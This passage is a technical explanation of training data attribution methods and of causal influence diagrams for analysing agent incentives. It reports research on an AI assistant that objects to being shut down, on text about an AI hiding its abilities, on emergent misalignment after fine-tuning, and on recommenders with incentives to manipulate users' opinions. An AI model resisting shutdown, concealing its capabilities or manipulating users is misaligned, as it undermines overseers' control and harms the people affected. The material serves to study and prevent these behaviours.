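One solution was to preselect passages by TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores a document by the words it shares with a query, giving rare words more weight. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 best matches for each query. But this favours passages with the same wording, so it misses cases where the model generalised from a passage that expresses related ideas in different words.

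Their other solution, *query batching*, works because a training passage's gradient is the same for every query. They computed each gradient once and compared it with many queries at the same time. To fit hundreds of query gradients in memory, they compressed each one with a low-rank approximation. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, a rank-32 approximation needs 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The compression hardly changed the influence scores.

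This let the researchers scan unfiltered data. They estimated that for most queries, about 5 million passages would contain at least ten that were as influential as the top ten from TF-IDF. For most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages, or about 5 billion tokens.

### What the 2023 study found

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But for eight queries that Grosse and colleagues examined in the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1, so no single passage came close to explaining a completion of many words. They concluded that the model had learned these responses from many passages together and was probably not copying.

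The researchers tested whether the method could detect copying by running it on six famous passages that the model could recite. The most influential training passages all contained the exact text, but some had low scores despite their high rank. The top passage for a section of the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while the top one for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009. A plausible reason is that a model that has seen a sentence many times gains little from one more copy. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model could have done without such passages altogether.

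For larger models, highly influential passages had more abstract similarities to the query. The table gives examples for the smallest and largest models.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant objects to being shut down | A history of Anglican bishops in colonial America | A scene in which the computer Hal tells a spaceship's crew that it enjoys working with them |
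| A word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit about clips in an elevator accident | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
| Code for a binary search, with uninformative variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search program in Java |
| A plan for making many paperclips | The word "paper" repeated over and over | An article about an AI hiding its abilities to protect itself |

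These examples were selected, and some were only the second, third or fourth most influential. Grosse and colleagues also filtered out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. Such passages often looked irrelevant, but it was unclear whether they reflected errors in the method or real effects.

Broader comparisons showed the same trend. When a user tricked the assistant into describing Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, the 50 most influential passages for the smallest model all shared keywords with the query, such as "Nickelback". The top 50 for the largest model included political satire, fake news and parodies. Grosse and colleagues also translated two English queries into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that had most influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with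 model size. For simple facts, by contrast, even the smallest model often drew on passages that contained the answer.

The shutdown query bears most directly on alignment. The top passages for the largest model included the scene with Hal and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that the assistant was imitating characters from its training data rather than planning to preserve itself. They called the evidence against planning weak, because a general ability to plan could come from many passages, none of which would stand out.

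On average, influence was spread evenly across the layers of the largest model, but the middle layers accounted for the most abstract matches, while the upper and lower layers responded more to shared wording. Many earlier studies analysed only the final layer to save time, and would have missed much of this.

The most surprising finding was that influence depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues asked which training sentences would help the model complete "The first president of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the invented name "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had high influence, even when the wording varied, but influence fell sharply when the name came first. Removing the office from a name-first sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

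Translation showed the same pattern. For an English-to-Mandarin translation query, reversing the languages in a training passage usually cut the passage's influence by a factor of ten or more. In one example, its influence score fell from 0.116 to 0.030, not much higher than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer's lower layers represent the words it has already read and its upper layers predict the next ones. If so, learning to recognise "Zorald Pfaff" as an input would not teach the model to produce it as an output. They tested this only with influence estimates and did not train a model on the reversed sentences, so they left open whether full training could overcome the problem.

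### The stated limits

Grosse and colleagues set out several restrictions on their results:

- They analysed only *pretrained* models, before any further training to turn them into assistants. Many of the responses came from a larger model that had received such training. The results therefore indicate which texts made a response available to a model, and not why the assistant chose it.
- They varied only the parameters of the MLP layers, which make up most of a transformer, and held the attention heads fixed.
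- They searched only part of the training data, so they probably missed some passages with more influence than those they found.
- Even the largest model was far smaller than the best models of 2023.

Another limit is that the Gauss–Newton Hessian treats outputs as linear in the parameters, so it can't represent learning that requires several layers to change together, as when an induction circuit forms. In the two-parameter network, when *u* and *v* are both 0, changing either one alone doesn't affect the output, so every example has zero influence. But raising both to 1 would change the output from zero to the value of the input.

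The method is harder still to extend to the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Many different parameter settings fit the relatively small amount of data used at that stage, so the outcome depends heavily on which one the optimiser reaches, and the influence formula has no term for the optimiser.

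## What influence estimates measure in deep networks

Grosse and colleagues did not check their influence estimates by retraining, partly because earlier comparisons on small networks had found poor agreement. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining and called influence functions in deep learning "fragile". *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the agreement varied with the network's width and depth, the penalty on large weights, the test example and the method used to approximate the inverse Hessian. Many researchers then switched to indirect tests, such as checking whether the scores pick out deliberately mislabelled examples. Such tests can show that the scores are useful, but they don't establish what the scores measure.

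### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues went from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs.

| Source | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Starts from the initial parameters | Starts from the trained parameters |
| Proximity | Lets the parameters move freely | Penalises distance from the trained parameters, through damping |
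| Non-convergence | Goes on lowering the training loss | Treats the trained parameters as already optimal |
| Linearisation | Follows the actual loss | Uses a first-order approximation |
| Solver | Needs no inverse Hessian | Approximates the product with the inverse Hessian |

The warm start matters when many solutions fit equally well. In the two-parameter network, retraining from scratch can end anywhere on the curve of best-fitting parameters, so most of the distance between the old and new parameters may be unrelated to the missing example.

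Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 shows the effect of non-convergence. Suppose training stopped at 3, short of the optimum of 4. Continuing without the 10 would lower the estimate by 0.5, to 2.5, while continuing with all five numbers would raise it by 1. Removing the 10 therefore lowers the result by 1.5, but the extra training offsets two thirds of that. Bae and colleagues regard this part of the mismatch as a flaw in using retraining as the standard of comparison, since people who ask about an example's influence don't want to know the effect of training for longer.

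They trained a range of small networks, each time leaving out one of 20 randomly chosen examples. In every kind of neural network, the first three sources dominated. The last two, which are the only real approximation errors, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. In a two-layer transformer trained on news text, non-convergence contributed most. In logistic regression, where the original assumptions hold, all five were small.

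More damping makes the linear approximation and the solver more accurate, but it also moves the estimate further from the result of unrestricted retraining. Removing more examples at once sharply increases the linearisation error.

### The proximal Bregman response function

If the first three sources are differences in the question, one can write down the question that remains. Bae and colleagues did so with the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Let θ₀ be the trained parameters and *f*(θ, *x*) the network's output. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

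(1/*n*) Σ *D*(*f*(θ, *x*ᵢ), *f*(θ₀, *x*ᵢ)) − ε*L*(*z*, θ) + ½λ|θ − θ₀|².

The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data. *D* is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above the loss's tangent at the old output. For the squared error ½(*y* − *t*)², it equals ½(*y* − *y*₀)², where *y* is the new output and *y*₀ is the old one. The correct answer *t* no longer appears, so the network is in effect training on its own earlier outputs. This makes θ₀ optimal when ε is 0, even if training stopped early.

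The second term rewards a higher loss on the example *z*, with ε = 1/*n* when *z* is removed. The third term, with damping constant λ, keeps the parameters near θ₀.

For the run that stopped at 3, and without damping, the PBRF for removing the 10 is 1.25, a fall of 1.75. The influence formula, evaluated at 3, predicts a fall of 1.4. As in the earlier calculation, the remaining gap arises because removing the 10 also removes its contribution to the curvature. Continued training gave a fall of only 0.5.

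The table shows how well influence estimates of the change in test loss correlated with three reference values, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
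| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, the first two columns are noisy, and the negative values probably mean little. The last column is clearly different, but its rank correlation across examples was still lower than the overall correlation, at 0.52 for LeNet.

An influence estimate therefore approximates how a trained model would change if it had to get worse at one example while keeping its other answers. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many uses, including finding mislabelled data, but it can't establish what a model would have been like without a document. If a document steered early training towards one solution rather than another, retraining without it could produce a very different model even if the PBRF showed almost no effect.

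Later work has used the PBRF as a reference. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) use it to study what happens when many examples are removed at once. The usual estimate adds up the individual scores, so a total near zero can mean either that no example matters or that large effects cancel. They divide the group into clusters of examples with similar effects and adjust the weight of each cluster. In tests on networks no larger than a small image classifier, this predicts the PBRF better than the plain sum.

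### Differentiating through the whole training run

Some researchers still wanted to predict the result of retraining itself. Two runs on the same data give different models because the initial parameters and the order of the batches are random, and nobody can predict that variation from the data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes both sources of randomness and predicts how that particular run would have ended if some examples had been weighted differently.

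With the randomness fixed, the run is a single function of the weights, and the chain rule gives its derivative. Suppose a single parameter θ starts at 0, the loss on a number *z* is ½(*z* − θ)², and the learning rate is 0.5. The first batch contains the number 4, which moves θ to 2, and the second contains 10, which moves θ to 6.

The calculation works backwards from the last step. The second step moved θ by 4, so the influence of the 10 is 4. The first step moved θ by 2, but the second step covered half the remaining distance to 10, which halved the effect of the first. The influence of the 4 is therefore 1, which matches the result of a run without the 4, where θ ends at 5 instead of 6. The calculation needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a run that has reached a minimum.

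To test this at scale, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of 1% of the training data and retrained with the same randomness. For each test example, they then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC averaged 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The existing methods included EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used.

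These results show that retraining is predictable when the randomness is fixed. They are a hard test for EK-FAC, which uses only the final parameters and so has no information about batch order.

MAGIC has three main limits:

- **Cost.** Each test example needs its own backward pass through training, which costs three to five times as much as the training run. For a single query this is cheaper than EK-FAC, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of queries.
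- **Smoothness.** A small change in an example's weight must not change the outcome erratically, and many standard training set-ups fail this condition. One remedy is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method can't measure the influence of the data in those steps.
- **Size of the change.** The prediction is still linear in the weights, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

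Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce the computation required. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can measure a weighted combination of many queries. They measured carefully chosen combinations and reconstructed the individual scores from the results. The table gives the rank correlations for 500 queries when 1% of the data is removed.

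| Backward passes | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | above 0.99 |

The method that uses a tenth of the backward passes achieves a little over a third of the accuracy, and each of its passes also needs an extra forward calculation. MAGIC's score on CIFAR-10 was lower here than in the original paper, and it fell to 0.78 when 5% of the data was removed.

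Other methods also trace the training run but use approximations that need less compute. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that these methods usually assume plain SGD, although developers train most modern models with AdamW, which rescales each step using past gradients. For a language model with a billion parameters, trained at a very low learning rate, they compared the scores with the true effect of dropping an example from one training step. Deriving the scores for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.33 to 0.67. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the corrected scores reached only 0.28. The linear approximation makes a small error at every step, so the total error grows with the size of the steps and the number of steps remaining.

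### Treating training as random

A developer who fixes the randomness in training learns about only one run. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example changes that distribution.

This gives a different explanation of the results from Basu's team. Suppose the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing an example shifts its average by 0.0001. It would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it just to make the standard error as small as the effect. Comparing one run of each would show almost only noise, even if the influence estimate were perfect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not fundamentally flawed.

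Removing a training example can also change how much predictions vary between training runs while barely changing their average. In a small regression problem, different examples had the largest effects on the average prediction and on the distribution of predictions. Removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution barely moved the average but made predictions vary far more from run to run. A developer could use scores that measure changes in the distribution to find data that makes training less repeatable.

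Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions without assuming that the loss is convex. Let *r* be the rate at which the parameters change as an example's weight falls. On average, a training step with learning rate η replaces *r* with

(1 − η*H*)*r* + η*g*,

where *H* is the Hessian and *g* the gradient of the loss on the example. If *r* settles down, it must satisfy *Hr* = *g*, so *r* = *H*⁻¹*g*, which is the influence formula. With η = 1, the update is the one that Koh and Liang repeated to find *H*⁻¹*g*, so training itself gradually performs the inversion.

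The proof replaces convexity with weaker assumptions. The learning rate must shrink on a suitable schedule, the run must settle at a local minimum, and descent on the loss from nearby parameters must converge there fast enough. The example's gradient must also be zero in flat directions, or *r* could keep growing there. The two-parameter network meets this last condition along the curve *uv* = 2. Even then, *r* can keep a component in flat directions that depends on the run's history and that the formula omits.

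The theorem also assumes that nonzero curvatures stay above some fixed level, which is harder to accept for language models. Ji and colleagues found no gap between large and small curvatures in Pythia-1B, and *r* takes a very long time to settle in a direction with very low curvature. A large model may therefore stop training long before the theorem's limit becomes relevant.

The published checks used small networks. On a concrete-strength regression problem, the correlation between influence estimates and derivatives taken through the whole training run was about 0.9 by the end of training. The component in flat directions barely affected the predictions. Estimating a distribution also takes many training runs, which few developers can afford for a large language model.

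### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

The Bayesian approach avoids inverting the Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the single trained model with an average over a posterior distribution near it.

The posterior density is proportional to exp(−Σ*w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the weight of example *i* and *L*ᵢ is the loss on it. Differentiating the posterior average of any quantity φ with respect to *w*ᵢ gives −Cov(φ, *L*ᵢ), so removing the example changes the average of φ by about Cov(φ, *L*ᵢ). If φ is the loss on a test example, a positive covariance means that parameters that do badly on the training example also tend to do badly on the test example, so the training example was helpful.

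For the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the posterior under a flat prior is normal with mean 4 and variance 1/5. The covariance between θ and the loss on the number 10 is −1.2, which is exactly the classical estimate. The two methods differ when the loss is not quadratic. The covariance still exists when the Hessian is singular, as long as the distribution is confined to a neighbourhood of the trained parameters.

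Kreer and colleagues give the current scale as about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and list how to choose the sampler's settings as an open problem. The settings matter because a covariance computed from draws as far off as those in Ji and colleagues' test on Pythia-1B would describe a different set of models from the intended one. The method also takes considerable computation, as it did when Wang and colleagues used the same kind of covariance to correct their reward model.

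### Finding relevant text

Developers also use influence scores to find the training text behind a behaviour, and a method can do this without predicting retraining accurately. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this use. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence they could identify as having it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. When only the first model learned the property, they checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences highest.

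The models had the architecture of GPT-2, an older language model, and the largest corpus had 5.6 billion tokens. To isolate the property, Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect counterpart. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property, for the best of three influence methods and for BM25, a keyword search formula similar to TF-IDF.

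| Property | Example | Share of top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars. | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore. | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland. | 35% | Lower |
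| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland. | 26% | Lower |

The comparison on facts is unfair to BM25. When two test sentences differ only in "France" and "Germany", subtracting one keyword score from the other leaves only the contribution of the country name. A sentence that mentions France but not Paris then scores about as well as one that mentions both. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

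Earlier studies had found keyword search hard to beat at retrieving facts. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues reported in 2022 that BM25, a keyword search method, outperformed a gradient method and a search based on text embeddings. In 2025 Tyler Chang and colleagues found that BM25 also outperformed TrackStar, an influence method built for language models, at retrieving text that states a fact. Laura Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

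The sentences that influence methods return instead are often related to the fact. With Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high because Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

A sentence can help a model learn a grammatical phenomenon that the sentence itself doesn't show. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but its pronoun agrees with "boy". Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether such sentences matter. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they identified the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not show the phenomenon directly, about 2.5% of the corpus. Then they removed these sentences and trained again from scratch.

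Removing the evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in each of five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less than removing the evidence did. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. Some of the largest losses were on phenomena the models had barely learned.

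Dai and colleagues interpret their scores as estimates of the PBRF, not as predictions of retraining. The scores nonetheless helped identify a group of sentences that affected retraining and that keyword search missed. The models had only 67 million parameters, and a group of 60,000 sentences can have a clear effect even if individual scores are unreliable.

### Explaining and changing behaviour

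Safety researchers often want to explain a trait, such as flattery, that no single sentence defines. A standard influence query uses the exact wording of one response, so it tends to return text with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the response with a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait. The influence formula then uses the gradient of the activation along this direction instead of the gradient of the test loss, and the rest stays the same.

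They also derived cheaper scores by leaving out parts of the formula:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian and the other matrices that depend on the parameters with the identity. The score then measures how far the training example pushes the activations towards the trait.
2. Approximate this push by the difference in activations between the training answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt. This is *projection difference*, a method already in use.
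3. Drop the model's own answer and measure only how strongly the training answer activates the direction. Kowal and colleagues call this the *vector filter*.

Scoring 1,000 examples took about 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The full method's figure excludes the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian.

The main test concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that were half harmless and half bad. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were, from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated the data better than standard influence functions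 on all four datasets. With insecure code, training on the whole dataset gave a score of about 1, while training on a subset chosen for its influence gave about 10.

The scores that take little compute beat standard influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice and extreme opinions, but were much less reliable when it did not. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in a dataset of wrong answers to maths problems.

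The method that needed the least compute did best on a real dataset, OASST1, which is a collection of conversations written by people, a few percent of them toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. With only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest, the model still reached 67, and its "evil" score was 0.8. All these "evil" scores are close to the bottom of the scale, so the absolute gain in safety was small. Kowal and colleagues recommend the low-compute scores when the training data and the intended use are similar, and the gradient methods when they differ greatly. Another advantage of the low-compute scores is that a developer can use them to screen data before fine-tuning.

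A ranking still doesn't show which feature of an example mattered. Kowal and colleagues therefore grouped the training data by features from a sparse autoencoder and added up the influence of each group. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, standard influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The second set looks like a better explanation, but some of the match is built in because the researchers had specified the trait in advance. Removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence also changed the retrained model's behaviour more, which is stronger evidence.

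The choice of method affects the explanation in other settings too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text embeddings or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information produced moderately similar rankings of the training data, but agreement between different kinds was low and varied with the task. A list of "most influential" examples therefore partly reflects the method that produced it, so a developer has good reason to test the list before acting on it, by removing the examples and retraining at least a small model.

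## Influence diagrams and causal graphs as a test of an agent's incentives

Researchers use influence functions and similar methods to look for the causes of something a model has already done. Developers would also like to know, before they train an agent, what its goal gives it reason to do. Alignment researchers study this with *causal influence diagrams*, which are unrelated to influence functions despite the name. These diagrams combine a tool for advising human decision-makers with a theory of cause and effect.

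### Pricing information

In 1966 Howard proposed measuring the value of information by comparing how well a decision turns out on average with the information and without it. He and Matheson later devised influence diagrams, which show such a decision as a graph.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to turn on his sprinkler. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, and the sprinkler also affects the grass. In the diagram, arrows run into the decision from the forecast and from the arrival of the newspaper, because he knows both when he decides.

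Suppose green grass is worth 10 to him and watering costs 4. The grass is green if it rains or he waters it. It rains on half of all days, and the forecast is right 80% of the time.

| What Mr Jones knows | Best policy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast nor weather | Always water | 6 |
| The forecast | Water if the forecast is dry | 7 |
| The weather itself | Water if it will be dry | 8 |

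The forecast is therefore worth 1 to Mr Jones, and the newspaper is worth nothing. Decision analysts later valued control in the same way. Ross Shachter and David Heckerman describe the value of controlling a variable as the most one should pay a wizard to do it. If a wizard made it rain every day, Mr Jones could leave the sprinkler off and get 10. The wizard's service is worth 3 to him if he already has the forecast.

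### Adding causes

In an influence diagram, an arrow between two uncertain quantities could simply mean that the first carried information about the second, whether or not it caused it. That is enough to calculate how much a piece of information is worth to a decision-maker, but working out what an agent can bring about requires knowing what affects what.

Pearl's *structural causal models* provide this. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random input, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The forecast, for example, matches the weather unless its random input produces an error. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for *X* with a constant and leaves all other functions unchanged. If someone changes the forecast to "dry", the sprinkler turns on but the weather stays the same.

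The model also defines counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. To evaluate one, we keep the random inputs as they were, make the intervention and recalculate. We can also limit the effect of a change to one causal path. For example, we can calculate how satisfied Mr Jones would be if he paid for the water but the grass looked as it would have with the sprinkler off.

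*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combines the two theories in a structural causal influence model, a type of model that the statistician Philip Dawid first proposed in 2002. All its arrows represent causes, including those that show what the agent knows when it decides. The model specifies a function for every variable except the decision. The agent supplies the decision's function, which is called its *policy*.

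Everitt and colleagues also changed the diagram's purpose from advice to prediction. A decision analyst draws the diagram to find the best policy for a client. Everitt and colleagues assume that training will find the best policy and use the diagram to predict how the agent will behave. The analyst's advice is sound even if the client ignores it, but the prediction can fail if the agent does not act optimally. How close trained agents come to acting optimally is an empirical question.

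The reversal also changes what one can calculate. The analyst can ask the client for probabilities and utilities, but a developer who is still designing an agent may know only the graph. The most useful results are therefore those that hold for any probabilities and utilities.

### Four incentive concepts

Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for an agent that makes a single decision:

- **Value of information.** The agent can achieve a higher expected utility if it observes *X* before deciding than if it does not.
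- **Response incentive.** Under every optimal policy, some intervention on *X* would change the decision.
- **Value of control.** The agent can achieve a higher expected utility if it also chooses the function that determines *X*.
- **Instrumental control incentive.** The decision affects expected utility by way of *X*. Formally, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if *X* took the value it would have had under some other decision, while everything else followed from the actual decision.

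The last definition, the instrumental control incentive, is the least intuitive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it by imagining two copies of the decision, one that acts only through *X* and one that acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy matters.

For example, when the forecast is dry, Mr Jones waters his grass and gets a utility of 6. If the grass instead looked as it would have without watering, it would be green only 20% of the time, but he would still pay 4 for the water, so his expected utility would be 10 × 0.2 − 4 = −2. Because these utilities differ, he has an instrumental control incentive on the grass.

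| Concept | Where it applies for Mr Jones |
|---|---|
| Value of information | Weather, forecast |
| Response incentive | Weather, forecast |
| Value of control | Weather, forecast, grass |
| Instrumental control incentive | Grass |

The forecast has value of control because a wizard could make it more accurate. The newspaper appears nowhere.

The four concepts developed from an earlier pair. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined an "intervention incentive" and an "observation incentive", which were essentially the value of control and the value of information from decision analysis. As predictions of behaviour, these were too broad. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that a chess program has an intervention incentive to make its opponent resign at once,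 even if none of its moves could achieve this. Similarly, a pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even when the altimeter is broken beyond repair. They therefore added two concepts, one limited to what the agent can affect and the other to what it can react to. The 2021 paper kept all four concepts and used the decision-analysis names for the older two.

The broader pair is still useful when the diagram may be incomplete. For example, people have found sequences of moves in *Super Mario World* that make it run arbitrary code, which a diagram of the intended game would not include. The value of control indicates which variables an agent would benefit from influencing in ways the diagram omits, and so which ones need protection.

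### Finding incentives from the graph alone

The test for value of information uses *d-separation*, a rule for deciding when one variable can carry information about another, given what is already known. One follows every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks each variable along the way:

- In a chain, A → B → C, observing B closes the path. Once Mr Jones knows the weather, for instance, the clouds that caused it tell him nothing more about the grass.
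- In a fork, A ← B → C, observing B also closes the path.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is closed until someone observes B or something that B affects. A burglar and a small earthquake can both set off an alarm. They are unrelated, but once the alarm rings, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

If every path is closed, the two variables are independent given the observations, whatever the functions in the model.

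*X* passes the test for value of information if it meets two conditions. It must not be an effect of the decision, because the agent could then observe it only after deciding. An open path must also connect *X* to a utility that the decision can affect, when the decision and everything else the agent observes are treated as known.

The forecast passes the test because the path forecast ← weather → grass is a fork whose middle variable is unobserved, which leaves the path open. The newspaper's only arrow leads to the sprinkler, so it has two paths to the grass. The first, newspaper → sprinkler → grass, is a chain, and knowing the decision closes it. The second, newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass, is open at the sprinkler, which is a collider, but knowing the forecast closes it. The newspaper is therefore useless whatever the probabilities and prices.

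The next two tests require first deleting the arrows into the decision from useless observations, such as the newspaper. *X* can then have a response incentive if a directed path, which follows the arrows, leads from *X* to the decision, and value of control if such a path leads from *X* to utility. For an instrumental control incentive, a directed path must lead from the decision through *X* to utility.

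A variable can have a response incentive but no value of information, or the reverse. In another example from the 2021 paper, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school they attend, the school affects their education, and education affects their grades. Race has no value of information, because knowing the school closes the path from race to grades. But it can have a response incentive, since a change of race could change the school and therefore the prediction. If the university hides the school from the model, the prediction no longer responds to race, but the model could become more accurate by observing it.

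### What "sound and complete" guarantees

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. *Soundness* means that if the graph fails the test, no choice of functions and probabilities produces the incentive. *Completeness* means that if the graph passes, at least one choice does, so no other test based on the graph alone could rule out more cases.

The completeness proof for instrumental control is short. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let each later variable on the path, ending with utility, copy the one before it. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If *X* took the value it would have had under decision 0, utility would fall to 0, so the incentive exists. The proof for value of information is harder, because an open path guarantees that two variables can be statistically dependent but not that an observation can improve the decision. Thomas Nielsen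 and Finn Jensen attempted a proof in 1999, but their criterion would have missed the value of knowing the high school in the university example.

A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. For value of information, paths without incentives seem to be less unusual than Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019. They thought such exceptions might be rare because a theorem shows this for statistical dependence. But if watering costs more than 10, Mr Jones never waters, so the forecast is worthless to him over a whole range of prices, although the graph is unchanged.

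The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is. A recommender that could gain one click in a million by changing users' opinions gets the same result as one that depends on changing them. And the conclusions depend on the graph being accurate. Everitt and colleagues consider this less of a problem here than elsewhere, since designers choose an agent's objective and often its inputs too.

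### The content recommender

The best-known application concerns a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. It bases its choices on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which then affect later clicks. The graph thus contains the path

posts → influenced opinions → clicks,

and the recommender can have an instrumental control incentive on opinions. For example, it might be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on, in which case posts that stir up strong feelings would pay off.

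To remove the incentive, designers have to break the path. They can't do much about its first half, because posts will influence people. They can change the second half by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. The reward then no longer depends on how posts change those opinions. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it continues to look for posts that suit the user.

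For some systems, designers can remove either the incentive or the ability to influence the world each time the system answers a question. A system that predicts bankruptcies could earn its reward with a self-fulfilling prophecy that frightens a company's investors. Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017 to toss a biased coin for each question. Either people read the answer and the system gets no reward, or nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded if it proves correct. The drawback is that some answers have to go unread, but the 2019 paper used influence diagrams to show that the system never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world through its answer.

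The redesigned recommender also has a drawback. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) examined the design, and a commenter on the post who had worked on a related design gave an example. A recommender suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one that doesn't interest them. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but it makes them so fond of pandas that they will click on every later panda post. The table shows the resulting average number of clicks.

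| Sequence | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The original recommender would show pandas. The redesigned one shows cats and gets less than half as many clicks.

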